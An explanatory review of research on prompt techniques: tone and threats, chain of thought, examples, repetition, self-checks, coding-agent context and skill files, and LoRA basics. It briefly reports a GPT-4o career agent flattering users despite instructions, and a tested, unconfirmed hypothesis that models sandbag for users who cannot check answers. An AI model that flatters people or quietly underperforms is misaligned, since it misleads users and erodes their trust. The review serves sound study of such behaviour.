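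Tone affected the accuracy of some small models in the larger test. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell from 70.9% with neutral prompts to 60.5% with extravagant flattery, and GPT-5-nano fell from 82.4% to 71.2% with death threats. These gaps are too large to be luck. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied by only about 1 to 2 points across all seven tones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with death threats. The researchers speculate that different tones trigger different modes of reasoning, but they have no direct evidence. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), which tested three other models, also found mixed results, with very rude prompts mostly doing slightly worse, especially on some humanities questions.

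Even the large effects may depend on making the model answer immediately. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) again used 570 MMLU questions but asked the models to reason step by step first. No model's accuracy varied by more than 3 points across the tones, and GPT-5-nano did marginally better with a threat than with a neutral prompt. The wording of the threats had also changed, so the reasoning may not fully explain the smaller differences.

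This paper was mainly about cost. Companies usually charge for each token a model writes, and the length of the answers varied with tone by up to 44.3%. The largest difference was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which averaged 1,222 tokens with the neutral prompt and 2,195 with the polite one. However, the neutral prompt asked for "the single letter" of the correct option, while the polite prompt asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. One rude prompt told the model not to "give any extra text", and another demanded an answer without commentary. The experiment can't separate the effect of rudeness from the effect of asking for brevity. A fair test would include a polite prompt that asks for a short answer.

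The original claim is still repeated, though the evidence no longer supports it. In *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, a *Fortune* article from November 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez led with the 2025 result and didn't mention that the same researchers had failed to reproduce the pattern. The article quotes Kumar as saying that rude and threatening language produces shorter responses, but in his own data, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest answers in response to the threat. Anthropic's usage policy now prohibits sustained cruelty toward its models, which gives Claude users another reason to avoid insults.

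### Verdicts for accuracy and style

| Rule | Accuracy | Style and format |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to emotions | Unsupported | Untested |
| Threaten the model | Unsupported | Untested |
| Offer a tip | Unsupported on models up to 2025, untested on newer ones | Untested |
| Assign an expert persona | Unsupported for factual questions | Conditional: more expert detail from most models, but less clarity and perhaps worse obedience to exact instructions |
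| Be polite | Unsupported | Untested |
| Be rude | Unsupported | Untested |

Calling emotional appeals "expired" would imply that they once worked, but the average gain with human-written prompts was already close to zero in the original data. Most of the style entries marked "untested" have that label because the experiments changed two things at once, such as adding both emotion and a request for reasons, or both rudeness and a request for brevity. A user who wants reasons or brevity can ask for them without the emotion or rudeness.

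## Do "think step by step", worked examples and repeated questions still help?

Asking a model to write out its reasoning, giving it a few solved examples and repeating the question all change the text from which it produces its answer, so they could more plausibly improve accuracy than threatening the model or offering it a tip. The early evidence for them was also much stronger, but it comes from models that behaved quite differently from today's.

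### Reasoning as scratch paper

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If a user asks for only the answer to 47 × 36, the model has to produce 1692 without writing down any intermediate results. If it can first write that 47 × 30 is 1410 and 47 × 6 is 282, each step is easy, and both results are in the text it works from when it adds them. Writing out the steps should help with problems that need several steps, and matter less for questions that only require recalling a fact.

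In their 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues gave models worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before asking them to solve new problems. They tested five models on 12 sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Kojima and colleagues then found that adding "Let's think step by step" had a similar effect without the examples. They tested 17 models, also on 12 benchmarks. Vaugrante and colleagues give the average improvement as about 40% in the first study and 36% in the second.

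### The 2024 replication

In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues tried to replicate five published effects, including the effect of asking a model to think step by step. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 on 150 questions from each of five benchmarks: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts), NumGLUE (arithmetic), ScienceQA (school science) and a set of cognitive reflection tests, whose intuitive answers are wrong. They picked the questions by hand because benchmarks contain many faulty ones. In CommonsenseQA, for example, a simple program could find punctuation problems in 10.9% of the questions.

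| Technique | What the prompt added | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | 0% |
| ExpertPrompting | An expert role | +1% |
| EmotionPrompt | One of the emotional sentences | +1% |
| Sandbagging | A description of the user as very educated or very uneducated | −1% in both cases |
| Re-reading | A second copy of the task | Significant gains on the two Llama 3 models; at most 2% on the others |

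An earlier study suggested that models sandbag, giving worse answers to people who seem unable to check them, but the replication found no sign of this.

Each prompt produced 4,500 answers, so an average gain of three points from "Let's think step by step" would very probably have shown up. The largest gain on any benchmark, averaged over the models, was 2.78 points on NumGLUE, which could be chance. The largest change for a single model was Llama 3 70B's loss of 11.33 points on StrategyQA. That loss is significant on its own, but it is the most extreme of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so it could also be chance. The published statistics appear to come from a test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. A paired test would have been better at detecting small gains, but the average would still have been zero.

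This null result doesn't show that reasoning is useless, because the models could also reason without the added sentence. The baseline prompt told them to write the final answer after a marker but let them write anything before it. GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average without the request to think step by step and 931 with it, and its accuracy was practically the same. So the experiment mostly compared some written reasoning with more of it. GPT-3.5, which often answered without explaining itself, benefited more than GPT-4o did, but not significantly.

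Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, extended the work to Vicuna and BLOOM, two older model families, and to a technique in which the model rephrases the question before answering. They again found almost no significant differences.

Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, reached the opposite conclusion from an experiment in early 2023, calling the gains from reasoning prompts robust across models and datasets. They asked six models 198 multiple-choice questions about common sense, science and medicine, using a plain prompt and nine others that asked for reasoning in different ways. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.71 with the plain prompt and 0.80 with "Let's think step by step", and all nine reasoning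 prompts beat the plain one. But averaged over the six models, the plain prompt scored 0.49 and the others between 0.47 and 0.54. "Let's think step by step" raised the score by more than 0.01 only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The gain on GPT-4 was probably real, but the other results are too weak to call robust.

"Think step by step" helped GPT-4 in 2023 but not GPT-4o in 2024, and these results needn't conflict. In between, developers had trained many models to write out their reasoning without being asked, so adding the instruction made less difference.

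### Mathematics and logic

Measuring how much reasoning helps requires comparing it with answering immediately. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 such comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences in 2024, and also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. For the baseline in their own tests, they prompted the model to give the answer at once and checked that the answers came early in the replies.

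In the published papers, reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. In the team's own tests, reasoning added as much as 66.9 points on a set of school mathematics problems but made little or no difference on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

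This fits the idea of reasoning as scratch paper. Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that written reasoning mainly helped with carrying it out. Having the model write the plan and an external solver do the calculation worked better still. If a model makes arithmetic mistakes, giving it a calculator may therefore help more than changing the prompt. The comparison between reasoning and direct answers also somewhat favors reasoning, which uses more computation. As Sprague and colleagues acknowledge, a fairer test would use as much computation on direct answers, for instance by asking several times and combining the results.

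The mix of tasks also helps explain the 2024 null result, since at most two of the replication's five benchmarks depended on calculation.

### Models that reason unasked

Every frontier model now reasons, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, and many let developers choose how much through an effort setting. DeepSeek reports that raising this setting from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while producing about 2.5 times as much output. So more reasoning can still improve answers, but developers no longer need to ask for it in the prompt.

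Adding "think step by step" to a prompt can waste time. The Wharton group that tested threats and personas also tested chain-of-thought prompting in a June 2025 report. According to the summary in Wharton's *Research and Insights*, models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20 to 80% longer.

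The best evidence on current coding agents comes from *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), by Weinberger and Hozez of the company PointFive. They gave 24 programming tasks to six large open-weight reasoning models and Claude Sonnet 5, changing only the user's instruction, and fixed their hypotheses and thresholds in advance. Asking for deep thinking made the open models write 1.6 to 2.2 times as much reasoning without solving more tasks. In a blind analysis, the longer reasoning typically contained no more hypotheses, evidence or checks than the shorter version. An instruction to propose several approaches and choose the best one multiplied the amount of reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4. The agents solved 95.2% of tasks with that instruction and 96.5% without it.

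Success rates were so high that the instructions had little room to improve them. In a separate experiment on harder tasks, a higher effort setting improved success for some models, but that experiment didn't test different wording. "Think deeply" may still help on problems that a model usually fails. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about Anthropic's suggestion to write "think thoroughly", although Anthropic compared those words with a handwritten plan, not with leaving them out.

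### Worked examples

Solved examples can add information that the rest of the prompt lacks, such as where a researcher draws the line between two labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, an influential 2022 paper by Min and colleagues, cast doubt on this by finding that models did nearly as well on classification tasks when the examples had random labels as when they had the right ones. This suggested that examples mostly show the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect. Later studies found that the importance of correct labels varied a lot between tasks and models, and that large models could learn from examples whose labels contradicted the usual meaning of the words, so the original finding doesn't justify careless labeling.

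In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) tested adding examples to prompts for GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off, and Llama 3.3. The models had to decide whether a text expressed gratitude, whether its author had found something positive in a bad experience, or whether it revealed negative core beliefs, sweeping judgments such as "people can't be trusted". The researchers wrote several versions of each part of the prompt, tried 50 random combinations, and kept the best and the worst. They then tried 50 random sets of four to ten examples with each of these prompts and again kept the best. They scored the winners on separate texts using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

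Adding the chosen examples to the best prompt raised F1 by 0.03 on average. Once those examples were in place, personas, requests for reasoning and explanations of the examples made almost no difference on average. Adding examples to the worst prompt raised F1 by 0.12 on average, and in one case from 0.55 to 0.81. The larger gain makes sense if examples mainly clarify what the instructions leave vague.

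The study supports testing examples more than adding whichever ones are at hand. Many of the random sets lowered the score, especially for the two harder concepts. When the researchers added written reasoning to the examples in the worst prompt, GPT-5.4's F1 for negative core beliefs fell from 0.81 to 0.45. The comparison with other techniques gave examples an advantage, because the researchers tried 50 sets of examples but only three personas. Only one of the six gains on the best prompts was statistically significant.

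Reasoning models can also benefit from worked examples, at least on an unfamiliar kind of problem. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles into order on a three-by-three grid. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 4 of 50 puzzles given only the rules, 11 when it also had three worked solutions, and 15 when those solutions demonstrated a search procedure. The rise from 4 to 15 is probably not due to chance. GPT-5-mini also solved about 4 puzzles with the rules alone, but with either kind of example it solved fewer and more often gave up or asked for clarification.

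The benefit of worked examples on programming tasks seems to have shrunk in one model family. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, gave older and newer models 195 tasks, three times each. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 solved about 90 tasks instead of 82, while GPT-4o solved 85 instead of 83. Mistral Large still gained about nine tasks from the same examples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help either GPT model. These are only descriptive statistics, and a difference of a few tasks could easily be noise, so the smaller gain for GPT-4o is weak evidence that examples are becoming less useful. All the models tested are also old by now.

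### Saying it twice

Most language models process each token of a prompt using only the tokens that come before it. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes the options without any information about the question. Repeating the prompt solves this problem because everything in the second copy comes after a complete first copy.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this at Google on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sent the whole prompt twice and asked the models not to reason. Repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. The threshold for a win or loss was the 10% significance level, not the usual 5%, but chance alone would produce only three or four wins and about as many losses. Gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as the explanation predicts.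 Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

Some of the most striking gains came from two tasks that the researchers designed to demonstrate the effect. In one, the model had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score from 21% to 97%. The two tasks account for 14 of the 70 comparisons, so most of the wins came from ordinary benchmarks.

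When the models reasoned step by step, repetition won only 5 of 28 comparisons and lost 1. Leviathan and colleagues point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question, which provides a second copy. This would explain why re-reading, a very similar technique, did so little for most models in the 2024 replication, which let them reason. It's unclear why the two Llama 3 models benefited anyway.

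The effect of repetition also depends on what the prompt repeats. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), five models answered reading comprehension questions that appeared one, three or five times in the prompt, and repeating the questions didn't significantly improve their performance. The passage appeared only once, so the models couldn't process it again in light of the question.

According to *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026), repeating a whole prompt doubles the memory needed to store the processed prompt and quadruples the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. This matters much more for a long document than for a short question. On Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, full repetition raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 66.9 to 68.5, though the MMLU score fell from 62.5 to 60.3. Repeating only about 15% of the tokens, chosen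 because they were hard to predict from the text before them, gave an average of 68.3.

Repeating an image along with the question can help even when a model reasons. Prompts usually put the image first, so the model processes it before the question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, repeated both. Average scores on 12 benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash, and all three gains were larger than chance would explain. The researchers argue that written reasoning can't replace the second image, because the model adds text without processing the image again. In their tests, letting the models reason first reduced the gain from repeating only the question but barely changed the gain from repeating both.

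Developers sometimes repeat their instructions rather than the question, which seems to affect how well models follow the instructions more than how accurately they answer. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, gave seven open-weight models 300 medical questions and told them to work through eight steps, from listing the facts to reconsidering a provisional answer and giving a final one. Repeating these instructions raised the share of replies that passed an automatic check of all eight steps from 90.2% to 93.2%, but accuracy stayed at 60.21%. Readers may hardly notice the improvement, since in a blind comparison of 30 pairs of replies that the program had scored as improvements, 20 pairs looked equally good. It could still matter if software can process a reply only when every step is present.

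### "Check your answer"

Asking a model to check its work can fix mistakes, but it can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a check corrects one in five wrong answers and spoils one in twenty right ones. A model that starts at 80% accuracy stays there, while one that starts at 95% loses nearly four points. A more accurate model has fewer mistakes to fix, so a check has to spoil a smaller share of its right answers to improve accuracy.

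*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models of the time generally failed to improve their answers to reasoning questions by reviewing them without outside help, and sometimes became less accurate. Some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which isn't possible for a user who doesn't already know the answer.

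The 2023 comparison by Hebenstreit et al. included a prompt that told the model to answer, critique the answer and then reconsider. GPT-4 scored 0.76 with it, higher than with the plain prompt but lower than with seven of the other eight reasoning prompts. The average across all six models was 0.49, the same as with the plain prompt. A critique is also written reasoning, so GPT-4's gain may not have come from checking. Lavrenko's eight steps, which included a reconsideration, didn't help either. The models got 60.9% right without the steps and between 59.6% and 60.6% when the prompt included the steps once.

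Current coding agents already test their work, and asking them to be more certain mostly makes them repeat tests. In Weinberger and Hozez's experiment, such requests increased the open models' reasoning by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 and added about two tool calls after the task was solved, but did not improve the success rate. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a set of tests six times after they had passed.

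The opposite instruction can also cause failures. Weinberger and Hozez tried a prompt that told agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. It worked well on clearly specified tasks. But on an ambiguous one, agents failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because they hadn't read a requirements file in the project. With the ordinary prompt, none of the five runs failed. Five runs per prompt is very few, but the cause of the failures is plausible. Telling an agent which file to read or which test to run is more useful than telling it to be careful, since the file or test can provide information that the model's own answer doesn't.

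### Verdicts on accuracy

"Think step by step" is the clearest example so far of outdated advice, but it can still help models that would otherwise answer immediately, including many small models and some larger ones with reasoning turned off.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to think step by step | Expired on models that reason by default; conditional on others, where it helps mainly with mathematics and logic |
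| Ask it to think deeply or compare several approaches | Unsupported on coding tasks that agents usually solve; untested on harder ones |
| Show worked examples | Conditional: most useful when the instructions leave the task unclear, and only if the examples have been tested |
| Repeat the question | Conditional: helps when the model answers without reasoning, or when the prompt repeats an image with its question |
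| Repeat the instructions | Unsupported, though it may slightly improve obedience to a required structure |
| Ask the model to check its answer | Unsupported when the check brings in no new information |

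## Do standing instruction files help coding agents?

Many developers give their coding agents a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with standing instructions on matters like project structure, how to run tests and code style. The companies that make coding agents recommend these files, and several agents have a command that writes one. The format dates from August 2025. By early 2026, more than 60,000 public repositories had a context file, but nobody had published a large test of whether the files helped agents write correct code.

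### The first large test

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They built 138 tasks from past changes to 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file, once with the developers' file and once with a file generated by the agent's own command. They also used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from 11 popular Python projects. Those projects had no context files, so the agents worked only without a file and with a model-written one. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

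The table shows the share of the 138 tasks that each agent solved. The Claude model ran in Claude Code, the two GPT models in Codex, and the Qwen model in Qwen Code.

| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
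| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

With the developers' files, the agents solved 13 more tasks in 552 attempts, a gain of 2.4 percentage points that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Model-written files lowered the average success rate by 1.8 points on these tasks and by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite.

The evidence that instruction files raise costs is stronger. Model-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the other tasks, and developer-written files raised it by about 19%. These increases are statistically significant.

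The February version of the paper claimed more than its results supported. Its abstract stated that context files "tend to reduce task success rates" without distinguishing developer-written files from model-written ones, although the developers' files had raised the success rate of three of the four agents. It also described the average changes as a 4% increase and a 3% decrease, relative figures that look larger than the actual changes of 2.4 and 1.8 percentage points. The current version includes significance tests and concludes more cautiously that model-written files do not significantly improve accuracy.

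Many of the original task descriptions were vague, so the researchers had a model rewrite them as detailed specifications, which may have made context files less useful in the test. The same kind of rewriting raised the share of SWE-bench tasks GPT-5.2 solved without any context file from 57.0% to 70.8%. A developer who types one vague sentence may benefit more from a good context file than these agents did.

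### Obeying without improving

The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files. When a context file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Some of that gap may be because projects that mention uv are set up for it. But on the same tasks, agents used a project's own tools more often with a context file than without one. They also ran more tests and read more files, and GPT-5.2 wrote 14 to 22% more reasoning with the model-written files.

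An agent can follow every instruction in a context file and still solve no more tasks, because the file helps only when the agent would otherwise fail for lack of something in it. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, 35 because it writes faulty code despite understanding the project well enough, and five because it lacks a fact about the project. A perfect context file would raise its score from 60 to 65 at most, and the agent would spend time on the file's other instructions in all 100 tasks.

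Agents can also find much of the information on their own. Eight of the 12 developer-written files contained an overview of the code, but agents with a context file did not reach the relevant files in fewer steps than agents without one. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation, model-written files improved the results of the three agents they tested by 2.7% on average. A context file may therefore be more useful in a project that has no other documentation.

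The researchers also removed one topic at a time from the model-written files and retested GPT-5.2. Removing the instructions about testing cut the cost per task by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. The success rate fell slightly on the new tasks and rose slightly on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change was significant.

There was also a mismatch between obedience and results in a randomized trial of a very different agent. Over four days, young adults thought about their careers by either talking to a GPT-4o agent or answering nearly identical questions in a form. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) analyzed all 17,930 turns of the conversations. The agent followed rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length, but ignored rules about its manner. It praised people in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them,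 and it almost never challenged them, though its prompt included an instruction to do so gently.

The program was meant to help people explore careers and commit to one. In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who had talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than those who had filled in the form. The trial didn't compare different prompts, so it can't show which instruction, if any, caused the difference. Participants whom the agent pressed most often to decide reported the most doubt, but the agent may have pressed them more because they were already doubtful.

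### Why 17 tasks can't settle the question

A smaller experiment from July 2026 also found no clear effect on correctness. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python projects. Both agents received the same fifteen tasks, and Codex received two more. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times without a context file, three times with the whole file in its prompt, and three times with a set of wiki pages it could consult as needed. This produced 288 usable runs.

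Claude Code solved 53.3% of the tasks without an instruction file and 55.6% with either the file or a wiki. Codex solved 58.8% without a file, 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the wiki. Khatri concludes from an equivalence test that the true differences are smaller than 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

These limits are wide, but they are probably still too narrow. An agent typically passed a task on every run or failed it on every run, whatever the condition, so nearly all the information came from the few tasks with mixed results. If a context file would turn failure into success on one task in ten across all projects, a sample of 17 tasks would include none of those tasks about one time in six. Even if no result had changed on any of the 17 tasks, a file could still turn failure into success on as many as 16% of tasks overall.

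In Khatri's own simulations, the experiment detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time and one of 15 points only 13% of the time. With ten runs per task instead of three, the detection rate for the 15-point effect rose to 58%. Khatri nevertheless writes that adding repeats "barely helps", although the rate more than quadrupled. The advice to add tasks is still sound, and Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

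Khatri also examined failures in which the agent's code nearly passed, and attributed them to a lack of skill rather than a lack of knowledge about the project. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. This example is not entirely convincing, because a developer could have put that requirement in a context file. Khatri left open whether a file written for a specific task would help.

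### Tasks that are informative for only one agent

In Khatri's experiment, Claude Code passed one task from pdm, a Python package manager, in four of nine attempts, while Codex failed all nine. On another pdm task, Claude Code passed every time and Codex passed six of nine times. On six of the 15 tasks both agents attempted, one agent had a mix of passes and failures while the other always passed or always failed.

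If researchers choose tasks that are borderline for Codex and then test Claude Code on them, many of the tasks will be too easy or too hard to show whether a context file helps. Two careful studies could therefore disagree about the same file, so researchers need to check task difficulty separately for each agent.

Khatri suggests this might explain why earlier studies of context files disagree, but the explanation doesn't fit those studies well. Khatri describes the work by Gloaguen's team as a study of Claude agents, but three of the four models came from OpenAI and Alibaba. The study that supposedly conflicts with it didn't measure correctness.

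### Speed and cost

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small changes to ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time per task fell 29%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text the agent wrote fell 17%. The median total number of tokens processed, including everything the agent read, hardly changed.

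An agent can also finish sooner by doing less of the work. Lulla and colleagues checked whether 50 of the results were genuine attempts, but did not test whether the code was correct.

The results from Lulla's team still seem to conflict with the larger study, in which the developers' files raised GPT-5.2's cost per task from 38 to 54 cents. The choice of agent is an unlikely reason, because both studies ran a version of GPT-5.2 in Codex. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Lulla's team used only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, and only projects whose AGENTS.md described the code's structure and conventions. On a small change, knowing where to look could save a large part of the work.

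A single useful warning may save more time than a general description. The context file for opshin, one of Khatri's three projects, warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt on average and took 2,689 seconds. With the file in its prompt, it ran the suite 2.4 times and took 2,066 seconds. The wiki pages had a similar effect. The evidence is tentative because it comes from five tasks and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards. Codex did not get faster. But the warning plausibly explains the time Claude Code saved, and adding one takes little effort.

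### Skill files

A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached, and an agent loads it only when it seems relevant to the task. Skills have spread even faster than context files. The directory Skills.sh listed about 90,000 of them in early 2026 and more than 1.55 million in September.

The two main tests of skills gave very different results. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Skills selected by experts raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% overall, and from 37.6% to 49.2% on the software tasks. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software work, with ten tasks per skill and four agents. With the skills, the agents' code passed an average of 76.9% of checks,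 up from 76.6% without them.

The choice of tasks explains part of the gap. The *SkillsBench* team rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark's average overstates how much skills help on a typical task. Its tasks also required more specialist knowledge. Han's team had a model write the tasks from the skills. That should have favored the skills, so the tiny average gain is more striking.

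Of the 98 skills, 92 had no significant effect, four helped and two did harm. With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance could produce about five significant results, so some of these six may not be real. Two are more believable because the effects were large and in the same direction for all four agents. A skill for Viper, a configuration library, raised the score by 17.7 points. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill but in 20 of 40 without it. A skill on asynchronous programming in Python lowered the score by 17.0 points.

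Following a skill can cause a failure. In one task, Claude Code had to put four files in a folder called "ci". The skill contained a very similar template with a different location, and the agent used that location instead. It failed 14 of 16 checks, although it had passed all 16 without the skill.

A skill's benefit also depends on what the agent would have done anyway. A skill for Vitest, a testing tool, raised the score of GPT-5.4 mini in Codex by 41.3 points. That agent installed the testing tools on four of the ten tasks without the skill and on all ten with it. The other three agents installed them on nine or ten tasks even without the skill, and showed no consistent gain from it.

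Chance can exaggerate how much a skill's effect depends on the agent, though. Han and colleagues report that 40 of the 98 measured effects changed sign when the same model ran in Claude Code instead of Codex. If most skills did nothing, about half of the effects would change sign by chance. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that on 37% of the SkillsBench tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and agent software and hurt others. The study compared nine combinations, so some of those mixed results are probably noise too.

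Like context files, skills seem to work badly when the agent writes them. In SkillsBench, three agents that wrote their own skills before starting scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than they did without any. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the average loss was only 1.3 points, according to the survey *SoK* (2026). Some of the larger loss occurred because agents never found the skills they had written, or because writing them took effort away from the task. Agents have trouble finding the right skill even when the skills are good. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when agents had to pick out the useful skills from irrelevant ones or search a collection of 34,000.

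### Would shorter instructions work better?

In SkillsBench, skills of compact or standard length raised success rates by 19 to 21.5 points, while exhaustive documentation raised them by 0.7 points. However, the long and short skills belonged to different tasks, so the tasks may explain the difference. Gloaguen's team found no clear relation between the length of a context file and the success rate.

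*VibeMemBench* (2026) includes a better-controlled test, using records of earlier work that a memory system gives a coding agent. The researchers ran 62 cases in which the record was full of instructions, four times each. Deleting the lines with instructions led to 0.60 more successful runs per case, and deleting the same number of other lines, chosen at random, led to 0.48 more. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the agent less text, though someone who had tried only the first deletion would probably have blamed the instructions.

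Instruction files can also grow longer without working better. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) simulated prompts that went through 15 rounds of revision. Prompts without notes attached to their instructions ended up 84% longer than a reference version, while those with structured notes ended up 6% shorter. The software removed the notes before the working model read the prompt. The longer prompts met 38.3% of the requirements and the shorter ones met 39.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

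These results fit Anthropic's report that it cut most of Claude Code's system prompt without a measurable loss. No public experiment appears to have shortened a real product's long system prompt step by step yet.

### Verdicts by use

One of the main reasons to write a context file is to make agents follow a project's conventions, which counting solved tasks doesn't measure. Code can pass every test and still use the wrong package manager or ignore the project's naming rules, and the team might then reject it. Agents heavily use the tools that context files mention, which is good evidence that the files can prevent some of these problems. None of these studies measured whether agents follow broader conventions about style or design.

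| Use | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Solving more tasks with a context file | Unsupported, though developers' files may help by a few points, and model-written files may help in projects without other documentation |
| Saving time or money with a context file | Conditional: may speed up small changes or prevent a specific expensive mistake, but raised costs in the largest test |
| Getting an agent to follow project conventions | Conditional: works for named tools and commands; untested for style and design |
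| Solving more tasks with a skill file | Conditional: helps when the skill supplies a procedure that the agent would otherwise leave out |

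## Which supervised fine-tuning rules survive a fair comparison?

Context files and skills change what a model reads, while fine-tuning changes its weights. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the correct tokens of an example answer. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, takes much less and has become the standard alternative.

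### How LoRA works

A model stores most of its weights in large matrices, or tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each of these matrices as it is and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the original matrix, and W is the one the fine-tuned model uses. Training changes only B and A, two narrow matrices whose product is the same size as W₀. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and a higher rank allows a more complex correction to W₀. The constant α scales the correction.

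A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains only B, which is 4,096 by 16, and A, which is 16 by 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. This saves memory mainly because optimizers store extra numbers for every weight they train. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), Marek, Lotfi and colleagues needed 16 bytes per weight for full fine-tuning with Adam, a standard optimizer, and about 2 bytes with LoRA. For a model with 4 billion weights, full fine-tuning would take 64 gigabytes and LoRA about 8.

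In plain LoRA, B starts at zero, so the fine-tuned model starts out identical to the original but learns slowly at first. Suppose each matrix were a single number, with A = 0.02 and α/r = 1. If the first training step moved B from 0 to 0.001, the effective weight would change by only 0.00002, whereas the same step in full fine-tuning would change it by 0.001. Plain LoRA therefore needs a higher learning rate.

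Researchers have published dozens of LoRA variants. PiSSA sets the starting values of B and A from the strongest patterns in W₀, and MiLoRA uses the weakest. LoRA-GA sets them from the gradient, which the optimizer uses to update each weight. DoRA learns the size and direction of the weights separately. Some reported gains are very large, such as 37.2% for DoRA on commonsense questions.

### Plain LoRA against its variants

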